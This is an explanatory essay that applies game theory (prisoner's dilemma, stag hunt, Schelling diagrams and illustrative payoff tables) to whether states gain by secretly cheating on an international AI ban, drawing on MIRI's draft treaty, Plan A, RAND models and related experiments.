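# Why widespread compliance with an AI ban raises the payoff to a covert defector

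## What is the argument about secret cheating on an AI ban?

An AI ban is an agreement or law that forbids developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. A pause is a ban with an end date. People who propose a ban usually want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely.

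One objection to an AI ban is that the more widely it is obeyed, the more a party could gain by signing it and then cheating. If nearly everyone complies, a party that secretly keeps building has no competitors left, so it could more easily reach a technology that gives it power over all the others. The party that runs the inspections might find it easiest to cheat.

Some terms help to state this exactly. A complier keeps to the ban. A covert defector accepts the ban in public and breaks it in secret. The enforcer is whoever runs the system that checks compliance and acts on violations: an international agency, one powerful state, or several states together. The argument has four premises:

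1. Compliance removes rivals. Parties that obey the ban stop developing advanced AI, so a covert defector is no longer racing anyone.
2. Being alone brings a decisive lead, an advantage large enough that rivals can no longer catch up, resist or retaliate effectively.
3. The violation can stay secret for long enough. The other parties have a response window, which runs from the start of the secret violation to the moment when a response would come too late, and they fail to discover the project within it.
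4. The enforcer is the party least likely to be caught, because it knows what the inspectors look for and may face no inspector of its own.

Widespread compliance removes a covert developer's competitors, but the argument depends on advanced AI giving its owner a decisive lead. If it were only a good product, a lone developer would gain little beyond a monopolist's profit. The argument also depends on secrecy, because compliers who discover the project can restart their own or move to stop it. These two requirements conflict, since a large project reaches its goal sooner but is easier to find. The claim about the enforcer is separate, because ordinary signatories might have reason to cheat even under an honest enforcer. But if the enforcer is the likely cheat, giving it more inspection powers does not help.

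### What a ban would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in human extinction. The detailed draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could go on using existing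 models.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing alone would leave a covert defector with a smaller and smaller project to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the threshold for monitoring.

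An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Both countries could also verify compliance by their own means. The halt has no end date and might last for decades. It could be lifted under conditions such as a record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend).

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is less strict. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and the plan is a scenario running to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises it on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. A ceiling on capability then rises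 for both countries at the same time and by the same amount. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Plan A is still an AI ban in the sense used here, even though its limit changes over time.

Under Plan A, governments would police the firms on their own soil and could all check on one another, with no single global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The MIRI draft gives more authority to a central council. In both proposals, the leading enforcers would be the two states with the strongest AI industries, so they would be the best able to check a violation and also the best equipped to commit one.

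### Leaving openly and breaking secretly

A state can also openly stop complying. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander cites this as a precedent for how an AI agreement might collapse. An open exit warns the compliers, who can then restart their own programmes or impose sanctions, so the state that left is back in a race, perhaps with a short head start. If a state defects covertly, the compliers stay idle for as long as the secret holds.

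Scher and colleagues therefore propose different tools for secret and open violations. Inspections, chip tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers are meant to uncover secret violations. The draft relies on export controls, diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against open ones, with action to disrupt the project as a later step.

Breakout means a violation that reaches its goal before others can respond, and a state could achieve it openly if it moved fast enough. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that leaves AI chips in existence so that people can keep using today's models. They acknowledge that a state that decided to defy the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They accept the shorter warning and rely on strong verification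 and the political will to act on what it finds.

### The payoffs

Game theory gives a compact way to write down the temptation. Take two parties, each of which either complies or defects. Four letters stand for what one of them receives:

| | The other party complies | The other party defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This party complies** | R | S |
| **This party defects** | T | P |

The payoff to defection is T if the other party complies and P if it also defects. The incentive to defect is how much more a party gets by defecting than by complying, which is T − R if the other party complies and P − S if it defects.

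In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual compliance to mutual defection (R > P) and does better by defecting if the other side defects (P > S). The games differ only in the best response to compliance, which is to defect in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) and to comply in a stag hunt (R > T). The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Two self-interested players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, whereas mutual compliance in a stag hunt is stable as long as each side is confident that the other will comply.

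*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma and one of a stag hunt. Suppose that building a nuclear arsenal costs 1, and that a side which alone has one can take 2 from its opponent. Then R = 0, T = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both sides have arsenals and must decide whether to fire, knowing that the other can fire back. The post sets R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5, which is a stag hunt. Striking first brings ruinous retaliation, so a side's only reason to strike is the belief that the other is about to.

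The payoff to defection and the incentive to defect need separate names because compliance by others can raise the first without raising the second. In the arsenal example, a state that builds receives 1 if its opponent abstains and −1 if its opponent builds, so the opponent's compliance raises the payoff by 2. Abstaining would give the state 0 and −2 in those two cases, so the incentive to build, which is the gain over abstaining, is 1 in both.

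The argument about secret cheating is that a decisive lead puts T far above R for the defector and leaves the complier with a very low S. The table leaves out the chance of being caught, which a party considering cheating has to weigh because it gets T only if nobody stops the violation in time. The post itself disputes that T exceeds R, because whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it.

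### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a widely quoted version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring military dominance, and thought a lead of only months might be enough. He reasoned that any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Arms control would then be unstable because "breakout" was "too easy". He named two motives for breaking out, the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others would do so.

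In a note to the chapter, Aschenbrenner compares this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. Those left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by a cheat could not have overturned the balance. But a treaty-breaker could overwhelm everyone else when weapons are very few or technology is changing fast. He concludes that a party which secretly started a crash programme on AI "could gain a huge edge". He assumes the programme could be kept secret, and does not estimate how long it could stay hidden or how large it would have to be. The note predates both the MIRI draft and Plan A, so it does not deal with the inspections they propose. His remedy was for the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, which means the enforcers would also hold the lead.

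A 2026 post by Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts more weight on the absence of any deterrent. A state can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, and the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from firing. Ash argues that if AI is as powerful as supporters of a ban believe, building it and using it are the same act. A state that complied with the ban and learned of a rival's secret superintelligence only when the rival switched it on would have no means of responding and no time to build any. This is a stronger claim than Aschenbrenner's because it requires that no one discover the project until it is too late to respond. A state that discovered it halfway through could still act.

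Advocates of a ban account for secret cheating in their proposals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. That is one reason their draft requires states to locate existing chips and does not rely on voluntary declarations. Plan A assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, but puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10%.

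A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project never won, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. This is a good reason for China to sign but a much weaker reason to cheat, since the United States would also slow down if China complied. Cheating adds only the secret project's chance of success, minus its cost and the risk of exposure.

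Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favours a looser kind of limit, partly for strategic reasons. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), quotes his view that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress. He likens this speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Aschenbrenner counted much the same agreements as stable. A party that breaks a speed limit still faces rivals who are building, so it gains less than it would by breaking a ban. But Aschenbrenner also thought arms control was unstable during rapid technological change, and a speed limit on AI would have to work in those conditions.

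### Where things stand in December 2026

No international AI ban is in force, and the MIRI draft and Plan A remain proposals, but support for slowing down has grown quickly. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 23 September, the American senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). World leaders at the United Nations called that week for reining in the race, and Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. The laboratories have not endorsed a ban. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that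 pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026) dismisses this offer as far too small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

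## How does the gain from cheating change as more parties comply?

The claim that cheating is more rewarding when more parties comply can refer to the payoff to defection or to the incentive to defect, which is the difference between that payoff and the payoff to complying. The payoff to defection rises in almost any model of a race, because a defector with fewer rivals is more likely to win. But compliers also do better when fewer parties are racing against them, so the incentive rises only if the others' restraint helps defectors more than it helps compliers.

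Whether a party cheats depends on its incentive, which is the difference between the payoff from defecting and the payoff from complying. If the two payoffs are equal, the party has no incentive to defect, however large they are.

### Schelling's diagram

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) is about either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose each option. It includes a diagram that shows the payoff and the incentive separately. In the hockey example, players went without helmets because the others did, though one told *Newsweek* that they would all wear helmets, and nobody would mind, if the league insisted.

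For an AI ban, the horizontal axis shows how many of the other parties comply, from none to all, and the vertical axis shows one party's payoff. One curve shows that party's payoff if it defects, and the other shows its payoff if it complies. The incentive to defect is how far the defection curve lies above the compliance curve. Both curves can rise steeply while this gap stays the same, so the payoff to defection can increase without the incentive to defect increasing.

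Schelling used the diagram to extend the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. In his version, all parties have the same payoffs, and each does better by defecting, however many others comply. Each also does better when more of the others comply, whether or not it complies itself. If enough parties comply, the compliers do better than they would if everyone defected. Both curves therefore rise to the right, with the defection curve always on top. By Schelling's definition, wider compliance raises the payoff to defection in every such dilemma.

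Schelling's definition allows the gap between the curves to widen or narrow as more parties comply. He drew one pair of curves that spread apart towards the right, so that staying out becomes more attractive as the agreement gains members, and another pair that move closer together. A whaling quota can widen the gap, because restraint by other crews leaves more whales for a crew that ignores the limit. Sharing the cost of a lighthouse narrows it, because each new contributor makes it cheaper for the next one to join. Which pattern an AI ban follows depends on how much the winner of a race gains and how much the losers suffer.

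### An illustration with four parties

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Four identical parties have signed an AI ban, and each either complies or races. If anyone races, exactly one racer wins, and all racers have the same chance. Winning adds V = 12 to a party's payoff, being beaten subtracts L = 12, and racing subtracts c = 2 whether or not it succeeds. A complier gets 0 if nobody races and −L if anybody does.

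If m other parties race, a defector wins with probability 1/(m + 1) and loses with probability m/(m + 1). Its expected payoff is therefore

V/(m + 1) − Lm/(m + 1) − c.

For example, against two rivals this is 4 − 8 − 2 = −6. The table shows all four cases, with compliance increasing from top to bottom.

| Other parties racing (m) | Other parties complying | Payoff to defection | Payoff to complying | Incentive to defect |
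|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −8 | −12 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −6 | −12 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −12 | 10 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, the payoff to defection rises each time another rival complies, and it rises by far the most, from −2 to 10, when the last one does. The incentive to defect, which is the payoff to defection minus the payoff to compliance, rises from 4 to 10 as the first two rivals comply and then stays at 10. The last rival's compliance does not change the incentive because it adds 12 to both payoffs, since a defector is now certain to win and a complier no longer faces defeat.

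If m other parties are racing (m ≥ 1), a party that races instead of complying gets a 1/(m + 1) chance of winning V and the same chance of escaping the loss L. Its incentive to race is (V + L)/(m + 1) − c, which grows as rivals drop out. Once nobody else is racing, there is no loss to escape, and the incentive is V − c. When the last rival drops out, V therefore replaces (V + L)/2, which raises the incentive if V is larger than L and lowers it if L is larger.

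The next table keeps V = 12 and c = 2 and changes only the cost of being beaten.

| Other parties complying | Incentive if L = 4 | Incentive if L = 12 | Incentive if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a government wants to dominate others more than it fears being dominated, V exceeds L, and both its payoff from defecting and its incentive to race rise with each additional party that complies. If it fears domination more, L exceeds V. With L = 20, its incentive to race falls from 14 against a single rival to 10 when everyone else complies, even though its payoff from defecting rises from −6 to 10. An incentive of 10 is still higher than the 6 it has in a race among all four parties, and it remains substantial because an unopposed racer still collects V.

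### Greed and fear

Experimenters who study the prisoner's dilemma call the incentive to defect against a complier (T − R) "greed" and the incentive to defect against another defector (P − S) "fear". The name "fear" is slightly imprecise, because in the four-party example only half of a racer's gain against one rival, before costs, comes from its chance of avoiding defeat. The other half comes from its chance of winning.

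The same split applies to models with other payoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two AI powers, using illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. These reflect the value each country puts on survival and on strategic control, the cost of development, and some chance of catastrophe. The table lists them alongside two-party versions of the race and the philosophy teacher's two nuclear examples, one about building an arsenal and the other about firing it.

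| Example | Payoff to defection if the other defects (P) | Payoff to defection if the other complies (T) | Fear (P − S) | Greed (T − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an arsenal | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing first | −4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Race with L = 12 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Race with L = 20 | −6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Gan's pause | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

T is larger than P in every row, so the other side's compliance always raises the payoff to defection. The incentive to defect, which is fear when the other side defects and greed when it complies, rises only in Gan's example, by 0.3 compared with 2.2 for the payoff. The incentive stays the same in two examples and falls in the other two, becoming negative in the firing example.

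Compliance by others therefore removes fear as a motive for cheating but leaves greed. Much of the public case against slowing down rests on fear. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that leading American developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but also that no single lab can slow down alone without falling behind. A ban that everyone visibly obeyed would remove that worry, but not the motive of a party that wanted to win for its own sake.

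A party might also want the technology only to keep a rival from having it first. In the example, such a party would value winning at less than the cost of racing (V below c). It would be playing a stag hunt, so it would comply if it had convincing proof that the other side was complying. The argument about secret cheating applies only if at least one party's V is well above c.

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) describes the same two motives for not contributing to a group effort. Some people may hope to free ride on everyone else, and others may fear losing their contribution if the effort fails.

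Experimental results differ on whether greed or fear affects cooperation more. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) varied T and S across four one-shot games while keeping R and P constant, and found that greed had the larger effect. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that fear best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Mengel concluded that policies that make cooperating less risky are likely to work better than attempts to reduce temptation.

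Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-examined the 36 of Mengel's 73 one-shot games that were strict prisoner's dilemmas and in which mutual cooperation gave the highest combined payoff. Neither fear nor greed had a significant effect on cooperation in these games. In three new experiments with 1,993 participants in total, fear again had no significant effect. Greed reduced cooperation in the main experiment where each person played several games with different payoffs, but not in the one where each person played a single game. In one pair of games, raising T from 600 to 800 points and changing nothing else lowered cooperation among students from 49% to 36%. The most consistent influence was R − P, the amount by which the payoff from mutual cooperation exceeds the payoff from mutual defection.

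If governments behave at all like these participants, how much better they think a ban is than an open race could matter as much as the temptation to cheat. But the participants played for small sums and chose without knowing what the other person would do, so both fear of being cheated and temptation to cheat could have affected them. A party considering cheating on a widely observed ban is fairly sure that the others are complying, so making compliance less risky, as Mengel recommends, would do little to change its mind.

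Some evidence on fear comes from a game designed to resemble an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe option moved the player forward by 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose it about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and weaker evidence suggested that falling behind had the same effect. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need repeating. Players could also see each other's earlier moves, unlike the rivals of a covert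 defector.

### What the example leaves out

The four-party example leaves out the danger of the technology itself, which would make winning worth less. It also assumes that every party has the same chance of winning, that each chooses only once, and that nobody reacts to a violation.

When parties are unequal, a rival's compliance can reduce one party's incentive to cheat and increase the other's. Suppose that only two parties are left in the example (with L = 12 again) and that one of them would win an open race three times in four. If its rival races, the stronger party gains 16 by racing instead of complying, while the weaker party gains only 4. If its rival complies, the stronger party would win unopposed and gain 10, and so would the weaker party if it is able to finish the project. The stronger party's payoff would be 4 from an open race and 0 from the ban, so it would need some other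 reason to sign.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar asymmetry in a model where two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for each state to prefer pausing, both when its rival pauses and when its rival races. In some conditions, which they call Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it is less worried about losing control and sees a small chance of overtaking.

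Secrecy matters because the payoff of 10 in the four-party example depends on the others doing nothing. If a lone defector raced openly and one other party joined in at once, the defector would get −2, compared with 0 for complying. If all three joined in, it would get −8. Racing therefore benefits the defector if it stays secret, but not if others respond at once. Schelling noticed something similar about weapons. A person may want to carry one only if others do, which is a stag hunt. But he thought the risks of being armed depend on whether the weapon is visible, and that concealment could turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

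*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies related reasoning to an AI agreement between two states or blocs. It judges the agreement's stability by how much defecting first raises a side's chance of winning the race, which measures the incentive to defect rather than the payoff. Although either side could suddenly abandon an agreement that relies on verification, going first might bring only a small advantage, because the other side could also abandon it as soon as it detected the violation.

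Secrecy also leaves compliers unsure how many others are racing. Schelling usually assumed that people could see others' choices, and he warned that this case was often especially easy. If a party in a two-party game assigns probability q to the other secretly racing, its incentive to defect is (1 − q) × greed + q × fear. In the firing example this is 3q − 2, so a side holds its fire unless it thinks the opponent is more than two-thirds likely to shoot. In the race with L = 20 the incentive is 10 + 4q. Rumours of a secret project increase it, but it is still 10 when a party is certain the other is complying.

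Parties that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to comply, because a violation can start a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A firm's profit grows by a fixed percentage with each step of its own progress and shrinks as its rival advances. A step forward therefore earns more against a rival that has held back, so one firm's restraint raises the other's payoff and its immediate incentive to speed up. The firms also share a risk of disaster if they get too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of an endless race can keep both to a safe pace.

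That threat weakens if progress stays hidden. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new models internal for a time before release, a firm that defected could build a larger lead before its rival reacted. At those intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails once the delay is long enough. Their firms keep competing as long as no disaster occurs, so a cheated rival can always retaliate. But a covert defector that gained a decisive lead would not have to fear retaliation.

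## Does the danger of AI remove the temptation to cheat?

In the previous section's four-party contest, winning was a pure gain. But whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it, and the winner would then suffer along with everyone else. Many supporters of a ban conclude that nobody who understood this would want to cheat, which is true if the danger is large enough compared with the prize. How large it has to be depends on who is deciding, and the danger can shrink during a ban if researchers make AI safer.

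### Adding the danger to the contest

As before, winning adds V = 12 to a party's payoff, being beaten subtracts L = 12, racing subtracts c = 2, and exactly one racer wins. Let q now be the chance that the winner loses control of the AI it built. If that happens, nobody gains V or loses L, and every party, including the compliers, loses D = 24. These numbers are again illustrative.

If all the others comply, a party that also complies gets 0. A party that races alone wins V with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so its incentive to defect is

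(1 − q)V − qD − c.

If m others are already racing, somebody will win whatever this party does. It runs the risk of losing D either way, so D drops out of the comparison and the incentive is

(1 − q)(V + L)/(m + 1) − c.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Incentive if all others comply | Incentive if one other races | Incentive if three others race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
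| 0.2 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | −8 | 4 | 1 |

At q = 0.3, a party does best to comply if everyone else complies and to race if anyone else races, which makes the game a stag hunt. A party gains by breaking a ban that everyone else obeys only if q is below (V − c)/(V + D), or about 0.28.

Each extra ten percentage points of danger reduces greed, the incentive to cheat on full compliance, by 3.6, but reduces fear, the incentive to join a single racer, by only 1.2. Greed falls more because a lone defector creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, whereas a second racer joins a race that is already dangerous.

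A ban is also sensitive to suspicion. If one of two parties assigns probability r to the other secretly racing, its incentive to defect at q = 0.3 is −0.8 + 7.2r, which is positive once r exceeds 1/9. At q = 0.5, the party would keep complying until r exceeded 2/3.

### How dangerous AI has to be

The August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nearly the same model, but without a cost of racing. The game becomes a stag hunt when q exceeds V/(V + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but in this model that is true only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. The threshold does not depend on the loser's payoff, so fear of losing makes a party quicker to race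 when it suspects others but cannot turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

It is harder to say whether real decision-makers are past the threshold. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said it is above zero. At 10%, the danger removes the temptation to cheat only if a leader thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. The post calls that a conservative assumption, since catastrophe probably means extinction. In the contest example, D is only twice V, and a party that believes q = 0.1 still gains 6.4 by cheating. A commenter on the post pointed out that an individual ruler might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would make V very large. Whether the AI race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on what leaders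 value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that q is close to 1. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a state that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead, because building superintelligence with anything like current knowledge would be suicide. If q = 1 in the contest example, a lone racer loses 26, and a party does better by complying even if others race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the milder claim that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

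Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a state might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the contest example, such a state would gain 8.2 by cheating, and D would have to be nearly 16 times V to deter it. They think those odds are badly wrong, but because a state acts on the odds it believes, they still want monitoring and enforcement, with military force if a state presses ahead. They also cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. But North Korea was willing to build the weapons, so the comparison helps their case only with a government that already regards building superintelligence as equivalent to launching the missiles.

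Experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt that people respond strongly to a stated danger. In a race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players often chose the unsafe option even when their own risk of a setback could reach 90%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They were playing for small payments, though, and governments may behave differently when survival is at stake.

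Danger can also make up for poor transparency. Fudenberg and Koh use a single number, the effective hazard, to summarise the risk that two firms would face if they raced. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers it at rate 1, and safety research advances at half the top speed of development. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1 they can, unless progress stays hidden for too long. Above 1, a safe pace is stable no matter how long progress stays hidden. A disaster in this model permanently ends both firms' profits, so a firm that secretly gets ahead is mostly bringing forward the loss of its own profits.

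### States that only want to survive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants a belief held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes racing irrational. A rival might go to war to stop the project. Technology powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's constitution.

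They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, but they also describe a state that would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. A state concerned only with survival would build, but it would wait if verification brought the 20% below 10%.

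This example includes no benefit from winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than dominance, which in the contest example means setting V to zero. The incentive to break a fully observed ban is then −qD − c, which is negative even if AI is perfectly safe. Their assumption about motives therefore removes the temptation to cheat, however dangerous AI is. It is a fair reply to advocates of racing who appeal only to fear of China, but it does not apply to a government that wants to dominate.

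The other two dangers deter a covert defector less than an open racer. A rival can attack only a project it knows about, so the risk of war is no greater than the risk of discovery. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. A ruler who expected to be among the few in control might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement would hardly be necessary. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, if their table is read in the order that makes the game a stag hunt. A state with these payoffs should comply unless it thinks the other side is more than eight-ninths likely to be cheating. In the contest example at q = 0.3, the limit was one-ninth. Both games are stag hunts, so to judge how good inspections must be, an inspector also needs to know how far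 R exceeds T.

### When one side is behind

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated speed. Exactly one of them gets to artificial general intelligence first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both bear the expected cost of a catastrophe. In the letters used here, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

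(1/2 − x)(V + L) > qD,

and a stag hunt when the inequality runs the other way. With V + L and D both equal to 24, a slow country that keeps a one in four chance of winning gives a threshold of q = 0.25. If it has no chance at all, the threshold is 0.5. The more surely cheating brings victory, the more dangerous AI has to be before the agreement is stable. Compliers with a ban have stopped building, so their x would be close to zero against a rival they failed to notice.

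In the RAND model, both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead. Their model has four main variables: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage W, the cost of losing control D, and uncertainty about the technology, σ. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. If p is a state's chance of winning when both sides pause, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

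D ≥ (W/q)(1 − e^(−q/σ))(1 − p) − 1, with q = 0.15.

A second formula covers the case where the rival races. The table applies both formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). It shows how large D must be before a state pauses, first for equal rivals, then for a leader with an 88% chance of winning and for the laggard.

| | Equal rivals | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
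| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | always | 3.6 |
| Pauses if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals both race if D is below 1.6, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the rivals are in a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above 8.9 each rival pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, can occur only when there is a gap between the two states. With the gap in the table, it occurs when D is between 1.4 and 3.6.

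If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of eventually winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%. When D is 2 or 3, that increase is worth a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Awareness of the danger can therefore restrain the leader without deterring the laggard from cheating, which is the situation the argument about secret cheating describes.

But a pause in this model only postpones the contest, and the laggard can expect to lose when it resumes. The laggard would gain more from complying if it expected the ban to last, or expected to be level with its rival when the ban ended. Plan A raises the ceiling for the United States and China together, so the weaker side could expect to be closer to level at the end. A smaller prize also makes rivals more willing to pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals will pause together once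 D reaches about 0.8, half the earlier figure.

Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because concern is growing. They point to opinion polls, open letters and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so the signatures are better evidence that governments have heard of the danger than that they put avoiding it ahead of supremacy.

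### Cheating by a small amount

Some sceptics reply that governments afraid of AI would simply agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Suppose two parties set the limit at the level that is best for them jointly, where the ordinary benefit of slightly more capable AI equals the extra danger. For a party that goes slightly further on its own, the benefit and the danger cancel out, but it also gains an advantage over its rival. It therefore has a reason to cheat, however dangerous the technology is.

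Suppose each step past the best level gives such a party an advantage of 2 over its rival, and x steps bring a net harm of x². The party does best to cheat by one step, which gains 2 − 1 = 1. Two steps gain nothing, and three steps lose 3. If AI is four times as dangerous, so that the harm is 4x², the party does best to cheat by only a quarter of a step, which gains 0.25. Greater danger therefore makes the violation smaller and less rewarding, but some incentive to cheat remains.

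Setting the limit below the level the parties think best does not help. If the limit is one step lower in the first version of the example, the cheater still ends up one step above the best level, but has now exceeded the limit by two steps and gains 4 instead of 1. A very strict ban leaves more room for profitable cheating, because nobody thinks the first steps past the limit are very dangerous.

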